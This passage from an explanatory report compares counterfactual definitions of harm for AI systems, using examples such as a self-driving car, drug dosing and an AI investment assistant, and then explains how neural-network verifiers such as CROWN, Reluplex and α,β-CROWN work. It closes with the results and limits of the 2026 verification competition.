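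Both definitions can be applied to another of their examples. A self-driving car detects a stationary car ahead, which it would hit in 8 seconds. Its driver, Bob, is allowed 10 seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence without alerting him. Bob is injured, though less badly than he would have been in a collision with the other car. Let U be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if the car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the other car. Let the default level in Beckers and colleagues' definition be 1.

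| Alternative to hitting the fence | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| do nothing and hit the other car | harm of 0 | harm, but not "strict" harm |
| alert Bob, who avoids both | harm of 0.5 | strict harm |

In the first row, Beckers and colleagues hold fixed that the car did not hit the other car. If it had not hit the fence either, Bob would have been unhurt, so the car harmed him. They call harm strict only if the alternative would not actually have been worse, so the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Richens and colleagues can get a similar result with a version of their definition that counts only an action's direct effect, which gives a harm of 0.5 for hitting the fence.

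Suppose instead that Bob would have had a 40% chance of avoiding the crash if alerted, and would otherwise have hit the other car. With "alert Bob" as the default action, the expected harm is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the expected benefit is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

Both definitions of harm need a causal model and a value for each outcome. Richens and colleagues also need a default action and sometimes a choice of which effects to count. Beckers and colleagues need a default level and a list of the available actions. Neither team offers a general rule for choosing the default, and Beckers and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage. It lets the default depend on local custom, so a waiter who gets no tip is worse off than he could expect in the United States but not in a country without tipping.

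Each team has counterexamples to the other's definition of harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a doctor who follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug that causes a rare, terrible reaction. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. They reply that the default is only a baseline for comparison, and that in this case the baseline should be no treatment.

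Richens and colleagues give the counterexample of an officer who does not try to rescue a drowning soldier. An enemy sniper then shoots the soldier, but if the officer had attempted a rescue, a different sniper would have shot the soldier instead. If we hold fixed the fact that this other sniper did not fire, the soldier would have survived a rescue attempt. Under Beckers and colleagues' definition, the officer therefore harmed the soldier, although the officer could not have saved him. Richens and colleagues also point out that checking every combination of actions and fixed facts becomes impractical in large models, but Beckers and colleagues expect the models needed in practice to be small.

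### A ranking that goes round in a circle

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, raise a problem with rules that minimise the share of people harmed. They imagine three ways to treat a patient with latent tuberculosis and rank the outcomes from 1 (death) to 6 (a cure without side effects):

| Treatment | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| none | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| strong antibiotics | 2 for half, 5 for half |
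| weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths, 6 for a sixth |

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. A doctor who switches whenever a new treatment helps at least as many people as it harms would switch from nothing to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones. But at least two thirds of patients do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics, so most patients end up worse off than with no treatment.

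The circle arises because the baseline changes after each switch. If the doctor always compared treatments with no treatment, each would have a single harm rate and no circle could arise, but someone would have to justify that baseline. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which a trial can measure. By this standard the three options tie at 3.5. But it cannot distinguish between the two treatments with 80% survival, which is what the counterfactual definition of harm was meant to do.

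Other researchers have tried to use such definitions despite these difficulties. *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a harm rate to systems that learn by trial and error, counting the individuals who do worse under an action that is better on average. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) studies software that gives an expert a shortlist of possible answers. The software can do harm only when the expert would have been right without it. Under certain assumptions, researchers can estimate or at least bound the average harm from data, so they can adjust the software to keep that harm under a limit set by the user.

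It is even harder to write a rule about what an AI system *believes* will cause harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) concludes that an observer can infer these beliefs only approximately from the system's behaviour.

### Meeting the objective and still doing damage

A specification may omit something important even if every term in it is well defined. In a study of drug dosing, Richens and colleagues fitted a model to data from randomised trials and chose doses in the standard way, by maximising the average effect of treatment. The chosen doses met this objective but were unnecessarily harmful. Adding a penalty for harm produced doses that were much less harmful and just as effective. The original objective could not reveal this problem because it did not distinguish between helping one patient more and harming another less.

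The same thing can happen with money. In another of their examples, Alice invests $80 and expects to get back $100, give or take $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds a guaranteed $10, or cancel the investment and return the $80. If it maximises the expected return, it multiplies the investment by 20. Alice can then expect $2,000, but she could lose thousands of dollars that she never agreed to risk.

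Penalising risk does not fix this. A program that maximises the expected return minus a penalty for its variance never makes the clever trade, however large the penalty. The trade leaves Alice's original market risk in place, so the program either changes the size of the investment or cancels it. With a penalty for harm caused by the assistant's own actions, the program makes the trade only if a dollar of harm counts about 13 times as much as a dollar of benefit. If harm counts 10 times as much, the program still multiplies the investment by 20.

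Critch and Krueger propose withholding some specifications from developers, which could reveal whether the developers have overlooked something like this. They compare this to testing a machine learning model on data kept out of its training. If a system meets requirements its developers never saw, that is some evidence that they were careful in general.

Withholding requirements from developers has drawbacks. Developers cannot use a withheld requirement during design, so they may discover a serious fault only after building the whole system. They also learn something about the hidden test from each rejection, so the test becomes less independent with use. Secrecy makes mistakes in the specification itself harder to find. The engineers behind ACAS Xu found an error in one of their properties by examining its counterexamples, and fewer people can do that if the property is secret. Withholding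 requirements therefore works best alongside a public specification that outsiders can criticise.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

Translating a requirement into logic does not settle these choices. Software can help with ambiguous grammar. For example, the 2026 method for signal temporal logic keeps more than one reading of a sentence. "The car must not harm its driver" is grammatically clear, but the person or language model translating it still has to pick a default, a value for each injury and a list of possible actions. If a language model fills these in, the resulting formula may be valid logic but reflect a decision that nobody knowingly made.

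Many of these decisions are about how much risk is acceptable. Someone has to decide how to weigh harm against benefit, how much average harm to allow, and how hard a self-driving car should assume the car in front can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues wanted regulators to choose the braking assumption. Regulators also need definitions. Beckers and colleagues counted more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act, and the Commission noted that stakeholders wanted the word defined.

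It matters who makes these choices, because a manufacturer may be able to satisfy a specification by changing what the system can do. Suppose the law forbade strict harm in the example of Bob's car. A car that can alert Bob in time but steers into the fence instead would break the law. If the manufacturer removed the alert, the only alternative to the fence would be the worse collision. The same injury would then no longer count as strict harm, and the car would pass verification because it was less able to protect Bob. To prevent this, the specification would have to cover which options a car must have as well as how it should choose between them.

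## How does a verifier prove a property of a neural network?

A verifier has to reach a conclusion about infinitely many inputs with a finite calculation. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, divides the methods into two families. Abstraction-based methods run the network on a whole set of inputs at once to find a region that contains every output. Constraint-based methods turn the network and the property into a system of constraints and solve it. Both families can be tried on this small network:

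h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y = h₁ + h₂

Each input lies between −1 and 1, and the property is y ≤ 2.5. The largest possible output is 2, so the property is true, but not every method can prove it. The two neurons receive z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023) uses the same neurons and inputs as the first layer of a slightly larger example.

### Interval bound propagation

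The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. It works forwards through the network and calculates the smallest and largest value that each quantity could have:

- z₁ and z₂ are between −2 and 2
- h₁ and h₂ are between 0 and 2
- y is between 0 and 4

Since 4 is more than 2.5, the result is "unknown". For y to reach 4, h₁ and h₂ would both have to be 2. But h₁ is 2 only when the inputs are (1, 1), and h₂ only when they are (1, −1). The calculation misses this conflict because an interval gives only a range of values, not the inputs that produce them. The problem gets worse in a deep network because each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide.

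### Replacing each ReLU with straight lines

Linear relaxation keeps track of the inputs by bounding each quantity with a formula instead of a number. Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018) introduced a well-known version, CROWN, in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*.

Suppose a neuron's sum z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. Over this range, the graph of ReLU is flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). It bends only upwards, so the straight line joining its two ends never goes below it. That line is 0 at z = l and has slope u/(u − l), so:

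ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. The line is least accurate at z = 0, where it gives 1 and ReLU gives 0. Any line αz with a slope α from 0 to 1 is a lower bound. If z never changes sign, ReLU(z) is always z or always 0, so no approximation is needed.

CROWN starts at the output and substitutes backwards until only the inputs are left:

y = h₁ + h₂

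≤ (z₁/2 + 1) + (z₂/2 + 1)

= (x₁ + x₂)/2 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 2

= x₁ + 2

≤ 3

The x₂ terms cancel, which could not happen with intervals. This lowers the bound from 4 to 3, which is still more than 2.5. The remaining error comes from the lines. At (1, 0), for example, both neurons output 1, but the upper line allows each to output 1.5.

In a deeper network, CROWN repeats the substitution for each layer. It uses the upper line for a neuron with a positive weight and the lower line for one with a negative weight. The second layer of Kwiatkowska and Zhang's network includes the sum h₁ + 3h₂. Intervals give an upper bound of 8 for this sum and linear relaxation gives 7, while the true maximum is 6.

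CROWN needs a neuron's l and u to draw its lines, so it does a separate backward substitution for every neuron. For m layers of n neurons each, the work grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for intervals. In 2018 Zhang and colleagues could still calculate bounds for a network with over 10,000 neurons in about a minute on one processor core.

Some verifiers use zonotopes, which describe each quantity as a weighted sum of shared unknowns between −1 and 1. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes such verifiers, including PyRAT and CORA. The unknowns can cancel as x₂ did above, and the usual zonotope for ReLU also gives y ≤ 3 here.

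### Branch and bound

The lines are needed only because a neuron can be on for some inputs and off for others. If we consider these cases separately, the network is exactly linear in each one:

| h₁ | h₂ | y is equal to | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 2x₁ | 2 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| off | on | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Every input belongs to one of these cases, so y is never more than 2 and the property holds.

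A network with 300 neurons could have up to 2³⁰⁰ cases, far too many to list. Branch and bound avoids listing them all by calculating a bound after each split and splitting further only where the bound is too high. Suppose the verifier first splits on h₁. If h₁ is off, then y = h₂ ≤ z₂/2 + 1 ≤ 2, which settles that half without splitting on h₂. If h₁ is on, the bound is x₁ + x₂ + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1, which can be as high as 3, so the verifier also splits on h₂. The proof therefore needs three cases instead of four. In a large network, settling a branch early can avoid very many cases.

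The order of the splits also affects how long verification takes. A common rule, BaBSR, estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the best. Another, filtered smart branching, calculates bounds for BaBSR's top few candidates before choosing one. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that filtered smart branching reduced the average time per property on one image classifier from 226 to 118 seconds.

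A verifier can also split the inputs. If we cut the range of x₂ into four equal parts, each neuron's sum covers a smaller range and the lines fit more closely. Linear relaxation then gives bounds of 2.4, 2.3, 2.3 and 2.4, which also proves the property. This works well with only a few inputs, but a small colour image has 3,072, and halving each input's range once would create 2³⁰⁷² parts.

### How a failed branch gives a counterexample

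Suppose the property were y < 1.5, which is false. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ goes up to 2. There is no approximation in this case, so the verifier can look for an input where the maximum occurs, such as (1, 0). Both neurons are on there and the output is 2, so it is a counterexample.

If some neurons are still unsplit, a high bound may be due only to the lines. The verifier can run the real network on the input that gave the high bound. If the output violates the property, the search is over. Otherwise, the verifier continues splitting neurons.

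Even after splitting every neuron, a verifier must apply each case's formula only to inputs that belong to that case. Suppose we want to prove that y is never below −1. When both neurons are on, y = 2x₁. This formula gives −2 at (−1, 0), but both neurons are off at that input, so y is actually 0. The verifier therefore has to include the conditions for both neurons being on, x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0 and x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Adding them gives 2x₁ ≥ 0, so y is at least 0 in this case.

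Looking for a counterexample before attempting a proof is often faster. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier described by Ladner and colleagues, first repeatedly adjusts an input in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation. If this finds no counterexample, it tries CROWN, then a version of CROWN with better slopes, and returns "unknown" if both fail. SobolBox instead relies on sampling and optimisation, and can report that a property holds when the outputs it has found stay within the limits. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound.

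Rounding can make a counterexample doubtful if it violates the property only slightly. In the 2026 competition, the organisers ran each proposed counterexample through the network with fixed software and required the input to meet the specification exactly. If the output violated the property only when they allowed an error of 0.0001, they accepted the answer but did not count it as evidence against another verifier's proof.

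### Encoding the network exactly

Constraint-based methods search for a counterexample, which here means values that satisfy the network's equations, the limits on the inputs and y > 2.5.

Each ReLU has two cases: z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0. In a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, one part picks cases and another checks whether the resulting arithmetic has a solution. Picking a case for every ReLU in advance could again mean checking 2ⁿ combinations for n neurons.

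*Reluplex* postpones these choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear constraints. It treats z and h as separate variables and temporarily allows h to differ from ReLU(z), then repairs the violations one at a time. Here is one way it could find a counterexample to y < 1.5:

| Step | x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | h₁ | z₂ | h₂ | y | Next problem to repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
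| start at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 1.5 |
| raise y by raising h₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | h₁ ≠ ReLU(z₁) |
| raise z₁ by raising x₁ | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | x₁ is above 1 |
| lower x₁ and raise x₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | h₂ ≠ ReLU(z₂) |
| raise h₂ | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | none |

The input (1, 0.5) is a counterexample, found without any splits. For the true property y ≤ 2.5, each repair only moves the violation elsewhere. After five repairs of the same neuron, *Reluplex* splits on it. With both neurons on, y > 2.5 would require x₁ > 1.25, which is outside the allowed range. The other cases are also impossible, so the property holds.

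*Reluplex* also calculates tighter ranges for its variables as it runs. If a neuron's sum is always positive or always negative within its range, the neuron needs no split. On the ACAS Xu networks, splitting on about 10% of the neurons was often enough to fix all the others. Proving Property 3 took an average of 1,240 splits per network, out of up to 2³⁰⁰ possible cases. When a branch leads to a contradiction, *Reluplex* also works out which split caused it. If it was the fifth of eight nested splits, *Reluplex* can undo the last three immediately.

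Designing a solver specifically for ReLU made a large difference. The team tried eight simple queries on two of the ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours each. Two general SMT solvers, CVC4 and Z3, solved none of them, and two others, Yices and MathSat, solved two each. *Reluplex* solved all eight, each within 93 seconds. For speed, it used rounded arithmetic. It regularly measured the accumulated error and restored its equations if the error grew too large. These checks make a wrong answer less likely but do not guarantee soundness.

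NeuralSAT, a newer verifier in the 2026 competition, combines bounds on the network with clause learning, a technique from satisfiability solvers. When the solver finds that a combination of choices is impossible, it records a rule so that it never has to try that combination again.

### Mixed-integer programming

Mixed-integer programming expresses the same choice with a variable δ that must be 0 or 1. For a neuron whose sum lies between l and u, the constraints are:

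- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)
- δ = 0 or δ = 1

If δ = 1, the fourth constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If δ = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h must be 0. A general-purpose solver can then maximise y under these constraints, and in the example it finds a maximum of exactly 2.

Such a solver usually begins by letting δ be any number between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program that is much easier to solve. In the example, the third and fourth constraints are h ≤ 2δ and h ≤ z + 2 − 2δ. Adding them gives 2h ≤ z + 2, or h ≤ z/2 + 1, the same upper line that CROWN uses. The linear program therefore also gives y ≤ 3, and the solver has to branch on δ to get a tighter bound.

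The constraints are correct for any valid l and u, but loose values make the search slower. If we knew only that each sum was between −10 and 10, the line would be z/2 + 5 and the first bound on y would be 11. Kwiatkowska and Zhang describe a verifier, MIPVerify, that calculates rough limits first and more precise ones only when they could help.

### How α,β-CROWN combines these methods

α,β-CROWN, which took first place in the 2026 competition, combines linear relaxation with branch and bound. The α refers to the slopes of the lower lines. CROWN sets each slope to 1 if u is at least as large as −l, and to 0 otherwise. In the example both slopes are 1, so the lower bound is y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. This fails to prove that y is never below −1. With both slopes equal to α, the bound is −2α, so reducing α to 0 improves it to 0 and proves the property. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast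 and Complete*, adjust the slopes automatically by gradient descent, the same kind of optimisation that trains neural networks. Every slope from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so the optimiser can stop at any time without making the result unsound.

Optimised slopes can give better bounds than an exact solution of the linear program. The linear program uses fixed values of l and u for each hidden neuron, but changing the slopes in earlier layers can also tighten l and u in later ones. This gives no improvement in the example, which has only one hidden layer. Changing the slopes also cannot improve the bound y ≤ 3, because that bound uses only the upper lines.

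The β refers to multipliers that represent the conditions of each split. Plain CROWN makes a split neuron linear but otherwise ignores the condition, which is how it could arrive at −2 in the case where both neurons are on. In that case, x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are both at least 0, so subtracting multiples of them from y can only lower it. For any β₁ and β₂ that are not negative:

y ≥ 2x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

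The bound is −2 when both multipliers are 0. Setting both to 1 cancels everything on the right and gives the exact bound, 0. The verifier finds good multipliers with the same kind of optimisation it uses for the slopes.

The verifier can also use these multipliers to detect impossible cases. If another neuron receives x₁ + x₂ − 1, it cannot be on while h₁ is off, because x₁ + x₂ would have to be both at least 1 and less than 0. Plain CROWN may still calculate a low bound for this empty case and never settle it, so splitting neurons with plain CROWN is not a complete method. With multipliers, the verifier can add β(x₁ + x₂) to the lower bound and subtract β(x₁ + x₂ − 1). Together these steps add β, so the bound grows without limit as β increases, which shows that the case is empty.

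Earlier verifiers handled split conditions by solving a linear program for every branch. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the multipliers make this unnecessary, and thousands of branches can be processed as one batch of matrix multiplications. Graphics processors are designed for such calculations. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) reports that one processor can handle tens of thousands of regions at once. On one image classifier, Wang and colleagues' method explored about 200 times as many branches as an older verifier based on linear programs, and its average time was a twentieth as long.

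Cutting planes can reduce the number of branches. A cutting plane is an additional inequality that is true of the network but rules out some of the impossible values that the lines allow. In the example, y ≤ x₁ + 1 is true in all four cases. It gives y ≤ 2 without any splits, but finding it requires considering both neurons together. α,β-CROWN can add such inequalities with two methods, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. For smaller networks, it can also use mixed-integer programming, with the optimised bounds as l and u.

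Wang and colleagues measured how much slopes, multipliers and splitting help on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They calculated certified accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly and on which the verifier proves local robustness. Plain CROWN reached 15.8% in about 3 seconds per image on an ordinary processor. PRIMA, which approximates several neurons jointly, reached 59.8% in 42 seconds. Their method reached 72.7% in 7 seconds on a graphics processor. Attacks on the network showed that no sound verifier could exceed 73.2%, at most 0.5 percentage points more.

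### Smooth functions and attention

Some networks use smooth functions instead of ReLU, such as the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Zhang and colleagues also bound these with straight lines. For positive inputs the sigmoid bends downwards, so any tangent lies above the curve and the line joining two points on it lies below the curve between them. Between 0 and 2, for example:

0.500 + 0.190z ≤ sigmoid(z) ≤ 0.535 + 0.197z

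For negative inputs, the tangent is the lower bound and the line joining the curve's endpoints is the upper bound. If the input range includes both negative and positive values, the upper line can start from the left end of the curve and touch it at a positive input, and the lower line can start from the right end and touch it at a negative input. CROWN finds the points of contact by repeatedly halving an interval.

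Splitting is less decisive for a smooth function, because no part of the curve is exactly straight. GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that handles such functions, divides the range into smaller pieces, where straight lines fit the curve better. Enough splits can prove the property if the true output stays well within the limit. But if the output only just reaches the limit, a small error may always remain, and the verifier may never reach an answer.

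Attention layers, which transformers use to combine information from different parts of the input, contain two further difficulties. They multiply pairs of quantities that both depend on the input, and they use softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The products can be bounded by lines too. If a is at most A and b is at least B, then (A − a)(b − B) cannot be negative. Multiplying this out gives:

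ab ≤ Ab + Ba − AB

The right-hand side is linear in a and b, so backward substitution can continue through it. If a and b are both between 0 and 1, the formula gives ab ≤ b. At a = b = 0.5, the upper bound is 0.5, while the product is 0.25. Doubling the width of both ranges quadruples the largest possible error.

Softmax computes each weight by dividing the exponential of its score by the sum of the exponentials of all the scores. A verifier can bound the exponentials, the sum and the division in turn, but each step may lose information. If there are only two scores, both between −1 and 1, either weight can be as high as 0.88. Separate intervals would allow both weights to be 0.88 at once, although the weights always add up to 1. The software library behind α,β-CROWN supports transformers, but these approximations make tight bounds harder to obtain than for a ReLU network of similar size.

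### The methods side by side

The table assumes exact arithmetic and a ReLU network with m layers of n neurons each. The last column shows how tight each method's bound is on the example, where the true maximum is 2.

| Method | Sound? | Complete? | Cost | Result for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound propagation | yes | no | low, grows as mn² | y ≤ 4 |
| Linear relaxation (CROWN) | yes | no | moderate, grows as m²n³ | y ≤ 3 |
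| Linear program with the same upper lines | yes | no | higher, and hard to run on graphics processors | y ≤ 3 |
| CROWN with neuron splits but no multipliers | yes | no | exponential in the worst case | y ≤ 2 |
| Branch and bound with multipliers (β-CROWN) | yes | yes | exponential in the worst case, but runs many branches at once | y ≤ 2 |
| *Reluplex* | yes | yes | exponential in the worst case | proves y ≤ 2.5 without calculating the maximum |
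| Mixed-integer programming | yes | yes | exponential in the worst case | y ≤ 2 |

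## How large and how realistic are the networks that can be verified?

The best public evidence comes from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held annually since 2020. The organisers run every team's verifier on the same networks and properties, using rented machines of equal cost. The 2026 edition had 13 verifiers, according to Ladner and colleagues. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists seven in the 2025 final ranking. α,β-CROWN won in both years.

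### The 2026 competition

A verifier earns 10 points for each property it correctly proves or disproves with a counterexample. It earns nothing if it runs out of time and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Each benchmark is a set of related properties. The verifier with the most points on a benchmark scores 100 for it, and the others score in proportion. The main track had 24 benchmarks, so the highest possible total was 2,400.

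| Verifier | Score | Properties settled (of 3,373) | Answers penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |
| NNV | 1149.5 | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1055.5 | 1,776 | 1 |
| Bright | 1000.5 | 2,048 | 0 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 1,677 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 1,551 | 14 |
| ACT | 650.3 | 1,558 | 10 |
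| nnenum | 489.3 | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 0 | 254 | 955 |

AI largely wrote the runner-up, Vibecheck. A team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It combines most of the known methods, including zonotopes, optimised slopes, mixed-integer programming and branch and bound on a graphics processor.

The scores are relative, so 100 on a benchmark does not mean that a verifier solved all of it. α,β-CROWN scored 100 on a set of traffic-sign networks by finding counterexamples to 36 of the 45 properties, and no verifier proved any of the other nine. The scores also depend on the choice of benchmarks, many of which are proposed by participants. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24.

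### How large were the networks?

The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on eight of the benchmarks. Parameters are the weights and constants that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Disproved | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
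| Lifetime of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Image classifiers (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Two-level lattice networks | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification of ACAS Xu has clearly progressed since 2017, when some properties took days to check and checks on others never finished. Three verifiers now settle all 186 within the limit of about two minutes each, and α,β-CROWN takes only a second or two for most of them.

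The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. Five verifiers settled every property of the lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. The transformers are about a thousand times smaller than the largest lattice network, yet α,β-CROWN left more than a third of their properties unsettled.

VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014, is the largest network in the competition. Each of its 18 properties is local robustness for one photograph, where only certain input values can change. α,β-CROWN proved 15 in 9 to 26 seconds each, but the other three took between 1,051 and 1,103 seconds each. Vibecheck proved one of those three, and no other verifier proved any of them.

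The properties tested on VGG-16 allow changes to anything from a single pixel to much or all of the image. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) describes changes to over 95,000 input values, and explains that a problem with reading the files ruled out changes to the whole image. But Ladner and colleagues say the largest changes cover all 150,528 values. The quick proofs are probably those where few pixels change. Changing one pixel switches few neurons on or off, so the calculation stays almost exactly linear however large the network is.

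The two vision transformers are tiny, with two or three layers, and classify only about 60% of the test images correctly. The properties allow each colour value to change by 1 on a scale of 0 to 255. ACT reported that all 200 properties hold, taking about a second for each, and earned the full 100 points. This accounts for most of the 56 points that α,β-CROWN lost overall. ACT may be right, but the benchmark is a weak test of that because its designers had removed images for which they could find a counterexample. A verifier that wrongly answered "holds" would therefore probably not lose points. Ladner and colleagues give the same warning.

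### How realistic were the properties?

Some benchmarks are close to industrial use. The aerospace company Collins supplied networks that predict how much longer an aircraft part will last. One kind of property allows 2 to 16 sensor readings to change by 5% to 40% and requires the prediction to stay stable. Seven verifiers settled all 62 properties.

Some benchmarks cover very little of what could happen in practice. One tests image classifiers for indoor robots against camera movements, which are a realistic concern, but the movements are tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre forwards or a rotation of 0.00025 degrees. A proof for this range provides little assurance about a robot that drives across a room.

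The safeNLP benchmark contains two networks that classify sentences. One recognises when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human, and the other handles medical questions. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers. To write a property, researchers generated many rewordings of a sentence, converted them all to numbers, and took the smallest box that contained them. The property is true if the network gives every point in the box the correct label. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 1,080 properties, of which 61% were false. A proof covers only the classifier, which has 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produces the numbers. A new rewording might also fall outside the box.

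Today's language models are far larger than these networks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters in 96 layers. That is over a thousand times as many parameters as VGG-16, and over two million times as many as the competition's transformers.

The properties to be verified also differ. Local robustness concerns one decision and small numerical changes to one input, whereas a language model receives text of varying length and makes a long series of decisions, each of which affects the next. A requirement such as "never help anyone build a weapon" applies to a huge range of conversations, and nobody has a formula for which answers would break it. Even a much faster verifier could not prove that a model meets this requirement until someone wrote a suitable specification.

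### Training networks to be verifiable

Developers can make a network easier to verify by training it for verification. Suppose the correct class scores 3 points higher than the next class on some image, but interval bounds guarantee only a margin of −1 when the image can change slightly. Ordinary training has little left to improve because the answer is already correct. Certified training includes the bounds in its objective, so it continues to adjust the weights until the guaranteed margin is positive.

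Ladner and colleagues give results for six networks trained by one such method, MTL-IBP. It trains a network both to resist the most harmful changes a search can find and to have good interval bounds. α,β-CROWN then checked local robustness on 10,000 test images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images and allowed change | Network | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
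|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 658 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 1,433 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 134 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 132 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 236 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 401 |

Networks trained only for accuracy classify over 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Certified training against pixel changes of up to 8/255, which people can hardly see, lowers accuracy to 57.19%, and certified accuracy is only 35.49%.

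Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 timed out, using almost 35 days of computing time. The timeouts also make it hard to compare networks. At 2/255, the wide network has a lower certified accuracy than the standard one, but if every unsettled property were true, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. The wide network may therefore be more robust, and its certified accuracy lower only because it is harder to verify.

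### Why larger networks are hard

*Reluplex* proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, here a counterexample. A problem in NP is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can be quickly translated into it. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore solve thousands of other hard problems quickly, and most computer scientists doubt this is possible.

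The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a network. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies all of them. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. The example clause becomes one neuron:

ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)) = ReLU(c − a − b)

If a and b are false and c is true, the clause fails and the neuron outputs 1. Otherwise it outputs 0. The puzzle is solved when the outputs of all the clause neurons add up to 0.

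The inputs could still take values such as 0.5, which are neither true nor false. Two more neurons per variable can detect this:

ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1)

This is 0 when x is 0 or 1, and positive in between. Suppose a verifier must check that no input makes both the sum over the clauses and the sum over the variables 0. The counterexamples to this property are exactly the solutions to the puzzle, so a verifier that settles the property also solves the puzzle.

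NP-completeness describes the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify. A competition benchmark called SAT ReLU uses this kind of translation on 100 random puzzles with up to 100 variables. Four verifiers returned the correct answer for all of them.

Difficulty also depends on how a network is written. If a neuron's sum z always lies between 1 and 3, the neuron is always on and needs no split. Replacing it with 2 + ReLU(z − 2) − ReLU(2 − z) gives the same output, z, but both new neurons can switch on and off, so they may need splitting. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, makes networks harder to verify in a similar way without changing what they compute. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck still settled all 120 of its properties, while the deliberately basic SuperSimple settled 43%.

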